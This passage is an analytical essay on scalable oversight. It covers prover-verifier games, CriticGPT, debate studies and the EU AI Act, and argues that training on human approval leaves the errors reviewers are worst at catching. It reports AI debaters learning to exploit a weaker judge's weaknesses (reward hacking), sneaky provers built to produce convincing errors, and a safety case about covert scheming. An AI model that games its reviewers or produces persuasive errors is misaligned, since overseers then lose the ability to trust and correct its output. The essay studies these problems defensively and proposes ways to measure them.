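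### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They train the solver only to get correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's final answer. The verifier again trains on convincing errors, which come from a sneaky translator that is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

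The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. The ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3% with the same kind of model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the ordinary game, because its prover had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible cause of the loss.

They didn't test the solutions on people. They observed that translations became shorter and more structured, but a reviewer could still find a tidy explanation of a wrong answer more convincing than the solver's muddled one. This is a concern because the solver is wrong 43% of the time and the translator has to present its answer anyway. In the mathematical version of the game, a faithful translator with a wrong answer has to persuade the verifier of something false, just as the sneaky one does.

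The reward they used in practice reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When the solver is wrong, a translation loses more reward the further its score rises above average. But a translation that scores below average loses 2 points, an even larger penalty, so the translator doesn't gain by letting a wrong answer look obviously wrong. The design therefore depends on the verifier, and later the human reviewer, to reject explanations of wrong answers. If people can do that, separating the two jobs would be a clear improvement, and a test like Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second one would be an easy way to find out.

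### AI critics

Developers can also give reviewers an AI-written critique of an output instead of changing how the model writes. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read an AI model's critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them.

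The critic learns from human ratings, so it could learn to write critiques that merely sound right. To guard against this, the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one real bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

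CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about fifty minutes per program. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons for mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. The assisted reviewers found about as many problems as the critic did by itself, with fewer invented bugs. Invented bugs and trivial complaints were the critic's main weakness. The researchers could adjust how many problems it listed, and longer lists contained more real bugs but also more false alarms.

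The effect on an approval follows from the two rates. The likelihood ratio changes by the factor

share of correct approvals that survive the critique / share of wrong approvals that survive it.

In the four-type example, the reviewer approved 88% of correct outputs and 71% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If critiques led the reviewer to reject half of the previously approved wrong outputs and a tenth of the previously approved correct ones, the ratio would rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5, to about 2.2. If critiques led the reviewer to reject half of both, the reviewer would reject more outputs, but the ratio would stay at 1.2.

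McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, using answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person read the answer along with the critique. That person agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked flawless-rated answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the critic selected which answers to recheck, which is itself useful. But a persuasive critique can also lead a rater to see a problem that isn't there, and the study had no independent standard for deciding which rater was right.

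### When a critique lowers the false positive rate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) directly measured how often a critique stops a judge from approving wrong answers. A stronger AI model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic's role was to help it check the answer, not to reveal hidden evidence.

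Adding the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five model pairings, and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. In these pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where it was about as good as the judge at this. There, the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence to summarise.

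A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the result gives developers two useful things to measure before they give a reviewer an AI critic: whether the critic is better than the reviewer at spotting errors, and whether the reviewer still checks the work after reading the critique. People may find it harder than expected to keep checking, since a busy reviewer has good reason to leave that to the critic.

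### What happens if the critic also helps the raters

None of these experiments trained the model under review against a reviewer assisted by a critic. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare models trained on ratings made with and without a critic's help, but they considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs during rating would lead to better models, and warned that a critic could add consistent biases of its own. The people who planted bugs did have to look for ones that the critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

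Suppose that, in the four-type example, a critic exposes two-thirds of the convincing errors, so that people approve only 10% of the exposed errors instead of 80%. The critic misses the other third and raises no false alarms. The table uses the same β of 0.25 as before.

| After training | No critic | Critic helps the reviewer only | Critic helps raters and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 78% | 78% | 89% |
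| Reviewer's false positive rate | 71% | 30% | 55% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Wrong and approved, as a share of all outputs | 15.5% | 6.6% | 6.2% |

The critic helps whether only the reviewer has it or the raters have it too. If the raters have it too, the model becomes more accurate, but the reviewer's approval adds much less information. Errors that the critic can expose become rare, so the errors it misses make up 65% of mistakes, compared with 29% if only the reviewer has the critic. About as many errors get past the reviewer either way.

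This is the same process that weakened the unaided reviewer, now at a higher level of skill. It also suggests keeping some help out of training. A developer might give the raters one critic and the reviewer another, which would work to the extent that the two critics miss different errors, though critics built from the same underlying model may well miss the same ones.

### Debate and the lone adviser

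In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so that each system, in trying to win, will point out the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with a lone AI adviser, which argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. Judging a lone adviser resembles ordinary review, in which a person reads one confident case for an answer.

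*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same QuALITY reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but its judges never saw the story. The debaters saw it and could quote from it. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, with 150 words each. When a single adviser replaced the two debaters, the adviser had 300 words per round so that judges read the same amount.

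People picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a lone adviser and 60% with no help. A person who can read the story scores about 89% or higher on such questions, so debate made up for most of what the judges lost by not being able to read it. Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Judgements with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of them were right. Judges were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters.

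Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. For each argument, they generated several candidates and used a language model to choose the one most likely to win the judge's approval. Greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate when there was only one adviser, because it improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. It made the judge more accurate when two systems debated, because it helped the debater with the right answer more.

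This is good evidence that optimising for approval can do less harm, or even help, when somebody argues the other side. But the comparison used AI judges, and the researchers selected among finished arguments instead of training the debaters. People did judge debates between the most persuasive models, so their 88% already reflects arguments chosen to please a judge, though that judge was a language model. Training debaters to win over human judges could find weaknesses in those judges that this kind of selection misses.

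The result also depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge couldn't tell. Most practical questions have no equivalent tool. A machine can easily verify a quotation from a source, but usually not a claim about what a patient needs or whether a plan will work.

### Newer debates with human judges

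More recent experiments use questions on which people already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from either two debaters or a single adviser. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

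In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people, who each judged one of ten little-known scientific or technical subjects, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about their subject. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Accuracy of human judges | Lone adviser | Debate |
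|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, with verified quotations | 60% unaided, 78% with help | 60% unaided, 88% with help |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped in all three studies, but a lone adviser helped only in the first, where judges could not read the story and the adviser's quotations were guaranteed to be accurate.

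The COVID-19 results imply that people ended up agreeing with the lone adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Only 56% of the positions they accepted were correct, while they were right 71% of the time when they rejected the adviser's position. A reviewer's agreement with an AI system may therefore be weak evidence that the system is right, even after three rounds of questioning.

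Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after a debate than after consulting a lone adviser, largely because the adviser talked them out of correct beliefs. Among sceptical people, the difference was 4.7 points and could easily have been due to chance.

Carro and colleagues' result is encouraging, but debate raised judges' accuracy to only 57.6%, when guessing between the two statements would give 50%. The rise from 41.3% is statistically significant. However, the published percentages suggest groups of about 90 people for debate and 80 for the lone adviser, so the gap between their final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be chance. Debate's larger gain may be partly because its judges started further below 50% and had more errors to correct.

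A weighted combination of several judges' votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also asked a related question after the debate to see whether people had learned something more general, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% wasn't statistically significant.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. In one set of tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and apparently lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the second change fell just short of statistical significance. This matters for training because developers who use debate to produce rewards will want AI to do most of the judging.

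### Debaters trained to win

All the results above with human judges come from debaters that hadn't trained against their judges. The evidence on trained debaters involves AI judges and is mixed. Carro and colleagues, in their review of related work, mention an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters were trained by reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues also cite Kenton and colleagues, who found less reward hacking after debate training than after ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

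These two findings are compatible. An opponent can expose many of the tricks that would fool a judge who hears only one side, so training on debates may produce fewer of them. The remaining tricks are those an opponent can't expose in a way the judge understands, and those that sway the judge whatever the opponent says, such as an appeal to a common prejudice. Debate therefore has the same limit as an AI critic, because the judge still misses the errors it doesn't help them see.

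The prover-verifier game addresses this by retraining the verifier on known errors after every round, which debate does not do. It may be possible to retrain human reviewers in a similar way. Developers could have experts with plenty of time determine which outputs are correct in samples taken before and after training debaters or critic-assisted models, then compare the aided reviewers' false positive rates on the two samples. If the rate rises, showing reviewers the errors they missed might lower it again. Liang and colleagues' test of hindsight feedback is the closest to this in method because it measured how much people actually benefited from trained models, but it gave them no critic or opposing debater.

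### Use by the leading companies

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight methods in production. These methods, which include debate and critics, are meant for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. The statement is a passing remark in a paper on another subject, and the paper offers no systematic search to support it.

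The research described here is consistent with it. McAleese and colleagues came closest to production use when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT's real training data, with contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers. They presented this as an experiment and didn't report that OpenAI had made the critic a regular part of rating. Kirchner and colleagues also built their models for research, and the debate experiments took place outside any company's training process.

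DeepSeek and Anthropic have described using AI models to grade answers during training, and Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's programmers rely partly on automatic code reviews. These practices don't contradict the claim, because an AI grader or automatic reviewer can replace a person's judgement without improving it. Some companies may use critics without saying so. The lack of a documented case mainly means that outsiders have no results from large-scale use, including on whether a critic keeps helping after months of training against the people it assists.

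## The case against relying on a human reviewer as the safety check

Critic models and debate are still mostly research methods, so the usual safeguard is a person who reads an AI system's advice and decides whether to follow it. This safeguard makes sense if the person can see what is wrong with bad advice, but training on approval tends to leave the errors that people are worst at seeing.

### A tool that advises and a person who decides

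In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. He was criticising the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the charity assumed that such an AI would act on its own.

Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the user can take, adjust or ignore. A "tool" like this and an "agent" both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results and other good options, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive, because a program that only calculates and displays doesn't want anything. He also thought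 that complex plans usually fail without feedback, which people can give if they see each proposal before it takes effect.

Karnofsky's argument addresses deliberate trickery. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, and he limited his claim to software in which programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it. A language model trained on approval is harder to separate this way, because the same network produces both the recommendation and the justification for it, and training pushes both towards whatever people accept. The justification can therefore mislead people even if the model has no goals. Kim and Lee restore some of the separation by pairing a solver with a translator, but the translator is still rewarded for convincing a verifier.

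A commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought driving directions were probably fine but worried about big, complicated plans that people follow without understanding them. The commenter expected most of the benefits of advanced AI to come from such plans.

The EU's AI Act gives human reviewers a formal role in overseeing "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers ("providers" in the Act) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Article 26*, on the same site, requires organisations that use the systems ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

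These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 says that human oversight matters most for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. So the law, like the tool AI proposal, relies on a competent person to notice problems that the other safeguards have missed.

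### The argument

The case against relying on this person has four premises.

1. People systematically miss some kinds of error.
2. The training reward has the same blind spots, because it comes from people's judgements or from something that imitates them.
3. Training on that reward raises the share of these errors among the errors that remain.
4. The reviewer has the same blind spots as the raters.

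If all four hold, human review is weakest at catching the errors that remain after training, however diligent the reviewer is. The argument doesn't depend on the AI system having goals, so restricting the system to advice doesn't help.

The four-type example supports the claim about diligence. Suppose a reviewer takes more care and approves only 5% of obvious errors instead of 10%. Before training, this lowers the false positive rate from 31% to 27.5%. After training, it lowers the rate only from 71.3% to 70.7%, because hardly any obvious errors are left to catch. Extra care then helps much only if it exposes convincing errors, and more of the same kind of checking may not do that.

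The conclusion is about how well the check works. The number of errors that get through also depends on how many the model makes.

### Whether people keep missing the same errors

There is decent evidence that people miss some kinds of error far more often than others. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily noticed faults that made the supplied checks fail, but fixed only 39% of the hidden ones. Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognised about half of the incorrect assertions.

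In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) respond to the objection that people may adapt to AI agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that search engines return results for people to evaluate, while agents ask people to authorise actions. Authorising an action well means keeping track of a long plan while the agent carries it out. The reply is good for agents but weaker for a tool that only advises, since reading a recommendation is fairly close to reading a search result.

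A better reason for doubt is that, to improve, people need to find out what they missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants got better at fixing hidden faults after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. A bank employee who approves a flawed credit assessment may never learn that it was flawed, especially if it led the bank to refuse a loan the applicant would have repaid. I expect reviewers to adapt where they quickly learn of their errors and to keep missing them elsewhere.

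### Rewards that don't depend on human judgement

The argument mostly fails for mathematics with known answers and code with thorough tests, because the reward doesn't share people's blind spots. When the reward in the four-type example depended only on correctness, the reviewer's false positive rate stayed at 31% and errors nearly disappeared.

An automatic reward based on simple tests can favor the same answers a hurried reviewer would. In work by Wen and colleagues, a reward for passing two simple tests predicted reviewers' approval better than correctness did. Even a perfect answer key can weaken review. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions became harder to check when only the final answer earned a reward.

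The effect of AI graders is less clear. A grader whose blind spots differ from people's would help by penalising some errors that reviewers miss, but one that learned from human preferences might share those blind spots. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the shift towards AI feedback weakens the hope that human feedback will correct a model's faults, since people then supply less of it. Still, if the human approvals came from tired people, replacing them with a good grader could be an improvement.

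### Whether convincing errors take up a larger share

The evidence is most contested on this point. The re-run of the question-answering experiment showed that missing text explained much of the original result. The programming result comes from ten reviewers and one small model trained under tight length limits.

The re-run damages the evidence that training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing than before, at least for ordinary training. However, the argument needs only the weaker claim that training is faster at removing the errors raters notice than the ones they miss. In the four-type example, this was enough to raise the false positive rate sharply even though convincing errors became no more common.

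The weaker claim follows almost directly from rewarding approval, because raters can't penalise errors they don't notice. It can still fail if optimisation is very weak, or if another part of the reward removes the errors raters miss as fast as the ones they notice. The leading developers combine several rewards and don't publish how they weight them, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift toward unnoticed errors is in a 2026 system.

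A defender of the design could accept all of this and reply that users are still safer because a better model makes fewer errors. That may well be true. In the example, 15.5% of outputs are both wrong and approved before training. With a false positive rate of 71%, that share falls only if the model's error rate drops below about 22%, which is almost exactly its error rate after training in the example. If the model were wrong 5% of the time, only 3.6% of outputs would be both wrong and approved, even with the same poor reviewer.

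If a model is usually right, weak human review matters little for drafting emails or suggesting recipes. But a system that was supposed to get its safety from the reviewer now depends on the model's accuracy instead, and the developer has to demonstrate that accuracy some other way. High average accuracy is also weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 contains a serious and convincing error, and reviewers approve 80% of these. An organisation that reviews a million recommendations a year will then act on about 80 serious errors.

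Better average quality also makes it harder to know when to relax review. In the four-type example, the reviewer catches less than a fifth as many errors after training as before, but just as many get through. Someone who judged risk only by the errors caught would think it had fallen by more than four-fifths.

### Reviewers who know more than the raters

The argument may not apply to a review process if the reviewer has something the raters lacked, such as expertise. In the example, an expert who approved only 20% of convincing errors would have a false positive rate of 19% after the AI was trained, compared with 71% for an ordinary reviewer. I find this objection the most persuasive, and it's also the most useful because it suggests what an organisation should spend money on.

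Independent data probably helps reviewers most. Suppose an AI system suggests the wrong drug dose and explains it fluently. A pharmacist who compares the dose with the patient's latest kidney test can catch the error even if nothing in the explanation looks suspicious. Extra time with the explanation helps only if the error is one that people find by reading more slowly.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Staff training and incentives mainly affect the reviewer's capability and effort. Training an AI on human approval affects how detectable its errors are, which the reviewer can't control and may not know has changed.

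A reviewer's advantage in expertise over the raters can also shrink. If developers hire the same kinds of experts as raters, the model improves, but experts will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. In the critic example, the assisted reviewer's false positive rate similarly rose from 30% to 55% when the raters had the same critic.

Experts may also lose skill by relying on the system they review. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which automation gives operators less practice and so leaves them least prepared when it fails. The evidence they cite for AI is uneven. Some of it is users' own accounts, and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity comes from people writing essays, a very different task from checking someone else's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which still seems a sensible precaution.

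Better tools are a partial answer too. Mitchell and colleagues agree that reviewers need them, but warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that users rarely examine every detail. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI system's. This seems more promising to me, because a persuasive argument can't influence a judgement that someone has already written down. However, the reviewer then has to do part of the work that the AI system was supposed to save, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

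### What a second reviewer adds

Organisations often respond to a weak check by adding another reviewer. Suppose an output in the four-type example now needs approval from every reviewer, all reviewers have the same approval rates, and their verdicts on each output are independent.

| Approvals required | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training | Correct outputs approved, after training |
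|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 71% | 88% |
| 2 | 20% | 56% | 79% |
| 5 | 10% | 29% | 57% |

Before training, 20% of errors get past two reviewers. Squaring the rate for a single reviewer would give about 10%, but the errors that get past the first reviewer aren't a random sample. About 77% of them are convincing, and the second reviewer approves 80% of those. Overall, the second reviewer catches 36% of what the first one missed.

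After training, 98% of the errors that get past the first reviewer are convincing, so a second reviewer catches only 21% of them. Bringing the false positive rate back below 31% would take five approvals, and with that many required, the reviewers would reject 43% of the correct outputs.

Assuming that reviewers' verdicts are independent is generous. It means that if a convincing error fools one reviewer, the next still has a 20% chance of catching it. In practice, some errors probably fool nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. In the extreme case where two reviewers always agree, the second adds nothing and the rate stays at 71%.

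The second reviewer's expertise matters much more than simply having a second reviewer. If an ordinary reviewer and the expert from the earlier example both have to approve, the false positive rate after training is 14%, compared with 19% for the expert alone.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, Article 14 of the AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the operator acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A second person should catch many careless mistakes, but if two faces look alike, both people may accept the same false match. It would then be more useful for one of them to check something else, such as where the identified person was that day.

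### When approvals become training data

The raters and the reviewer discussed so far are different people, but Mitchell and colleagues describe how one person can end up in both roles. AI agents repeatedly ask their users to approve steps, and users who get too many requests stop reading them properly, which they call "approval fatigue". If developers treat these approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the training rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review even less likely, so the next set of approvals is less reliable.

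The argument assumes that the reviewer shares the raters' blind spots, which is always true in this loop because they are the same people. Oversight can weaken without anyone wanting it to, simply because the developer measures approval when the real aim is correct action that someone has checked properly.

The four-type example shows what a second round of training might do. Suppose reviewers get used to good output and read less closely, so they now approve 95% of convincing outputs, whether right or wrong, 70% of awkward correct outputs, and 40% of obvious errors. Developers then train the model from the first round on these verdicts, again with β at 0.25. The last column uses these less careful reviewers for both training and review.

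| | After the first round | Second round, alert reviewers | Second round, tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 78% | 86% | 80% |
| All outputs approved | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 71% | 79% | 94% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong and approved, as a share of all outputs | 15.5% | 11.5% | 19.0% |

Most of the harm here comes from the reviewers' tiredness. Even without further training, tired reviewers would have let through 19.2% after the first round. Retraining on their approvals barely lowers that figure, whereas retraining on alert reviewers' verdicts would have lowered it to 11.5%. Tired reviewers no longer distinguish convincing errors from convincing correct answers, so the model can't learn the difference from their approvals. A developer who tracks the approval rate would nevertheless see it at its highest level so far.

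These numbers are invented, and Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as an untested possibility. The GPT-4o update resembles part of the loop, since OpenAI trained on users' ratings and then relied partly on users' reactions in deciding to release the model. To demonstrate the full loop, someone would also have to show that reviewers became less careful because of what the model had learned.

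Developers can interrupt the loop and still use user feedback. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training on approvals only if someone audits them against an independent measure of oversight quality. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay steady. This pattern may mean that reviewers are checking less carefully, but they may also be faster because the model has improved and its output is easier to read. Testing whether the same reviewers still catch known errors would distinguish these explanations.

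### Who answers for an error that training made hard to see

The advisory design is meant to ensure that a person answers for the result. This is reasonable for what the operator controls. An operator should answer for giving reviewers only thirty seconds per case, assigning reviewers who don't know the subject, or ignoring reviewers' warnings.

Training on human approval can leave in place errors that careful people approve. When a qualified reviewer checks carefully and approves one of these errors, it's less clear what responsibility means. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people with the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so. Blaming the reviewer might also make matters worse, because a reviewer who fears blame will reject more outputs. In the four-type example, most rejected outputs are correct after training, so the operator would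 lose a lot of good advice to stop a few more errors.

The developer is better placed than the operator to deal with these errors. It knows what it rewarded, what its raters could see and how the model's mistakes changed between versions. An operator usually knows none of this, and can't compare the model with an earlier version that it never received. This is a good reason to put some of the responsibility for detectable errors on the developer, though the operator still has its own duties.

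Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to provide high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, questions how anyone could enforce this duty and argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness also seems a poor remedy for convincing errors, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias may become more suspicious of everything and approve fewer correct outputs as well as fewer wrong ones.

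A more useful duty would be to measure how often reviewers approve wrong outputs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them. A developer could do this before release as follows:

1. Collect outputs from the trained model, and have experts with plenty of time and independent data decide which are wrong.
2. Mix the wrong outputs with correct ones, and give them to people who resemble the intended reviewers and have the same time and tools.
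3. Report both the false positive rate and the true positive rate. A reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect.
4. Repeat the measurement after each major round of training.

This wouldn't need a huge study. With 200 wrong outputs, each judged once, the margin of error on a false positive rate near 50% is about seven percentage points, which is easily small enough to detect a change from 31% to 71%.

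The choice of errors to test reviewers with matters more than the number. In the four-type example, 30% of errors are convincing before training and 88% afterwards. A developer that kept using the old mix of errors would measure a false positive rate of 31% when the real one was 71%. Errors that staff invent for the test could also make the measured rate too low if they are easier to spot than the model's own. The wrong outputs should therefore come from the version of the model that the developer is about to release.

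Operators could run smaller tests of this kind during ordinary work, as long as they remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance, and that any such measure can become a target. Reviewers might learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Operators could reduce these problems by reporting results for a whole team and changing the planted errors often.

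Without such measurements, even a careful safety argument may assume that human oversight works. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind starts from the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and infers that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The premise could be true, but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, case studies or data to support it, and called it an "intuitive analogy". They also couldn't tell what the oversight consisted of in practice.

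The AI Act may or may not change this habit. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. For now, the simpler tests look like the default. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that organisations asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

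Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively" and understand its limitations. A regulator could reasonably treat a reviewer's false positive rate as one of those limitations and require developers to disclose it, although the article doesn't mention this rate. An operator who learned that people like its staff approve 70% of a system's wrong outputs could then pay for independent data, restrict the system to low-stakes work or decide not to buy it.
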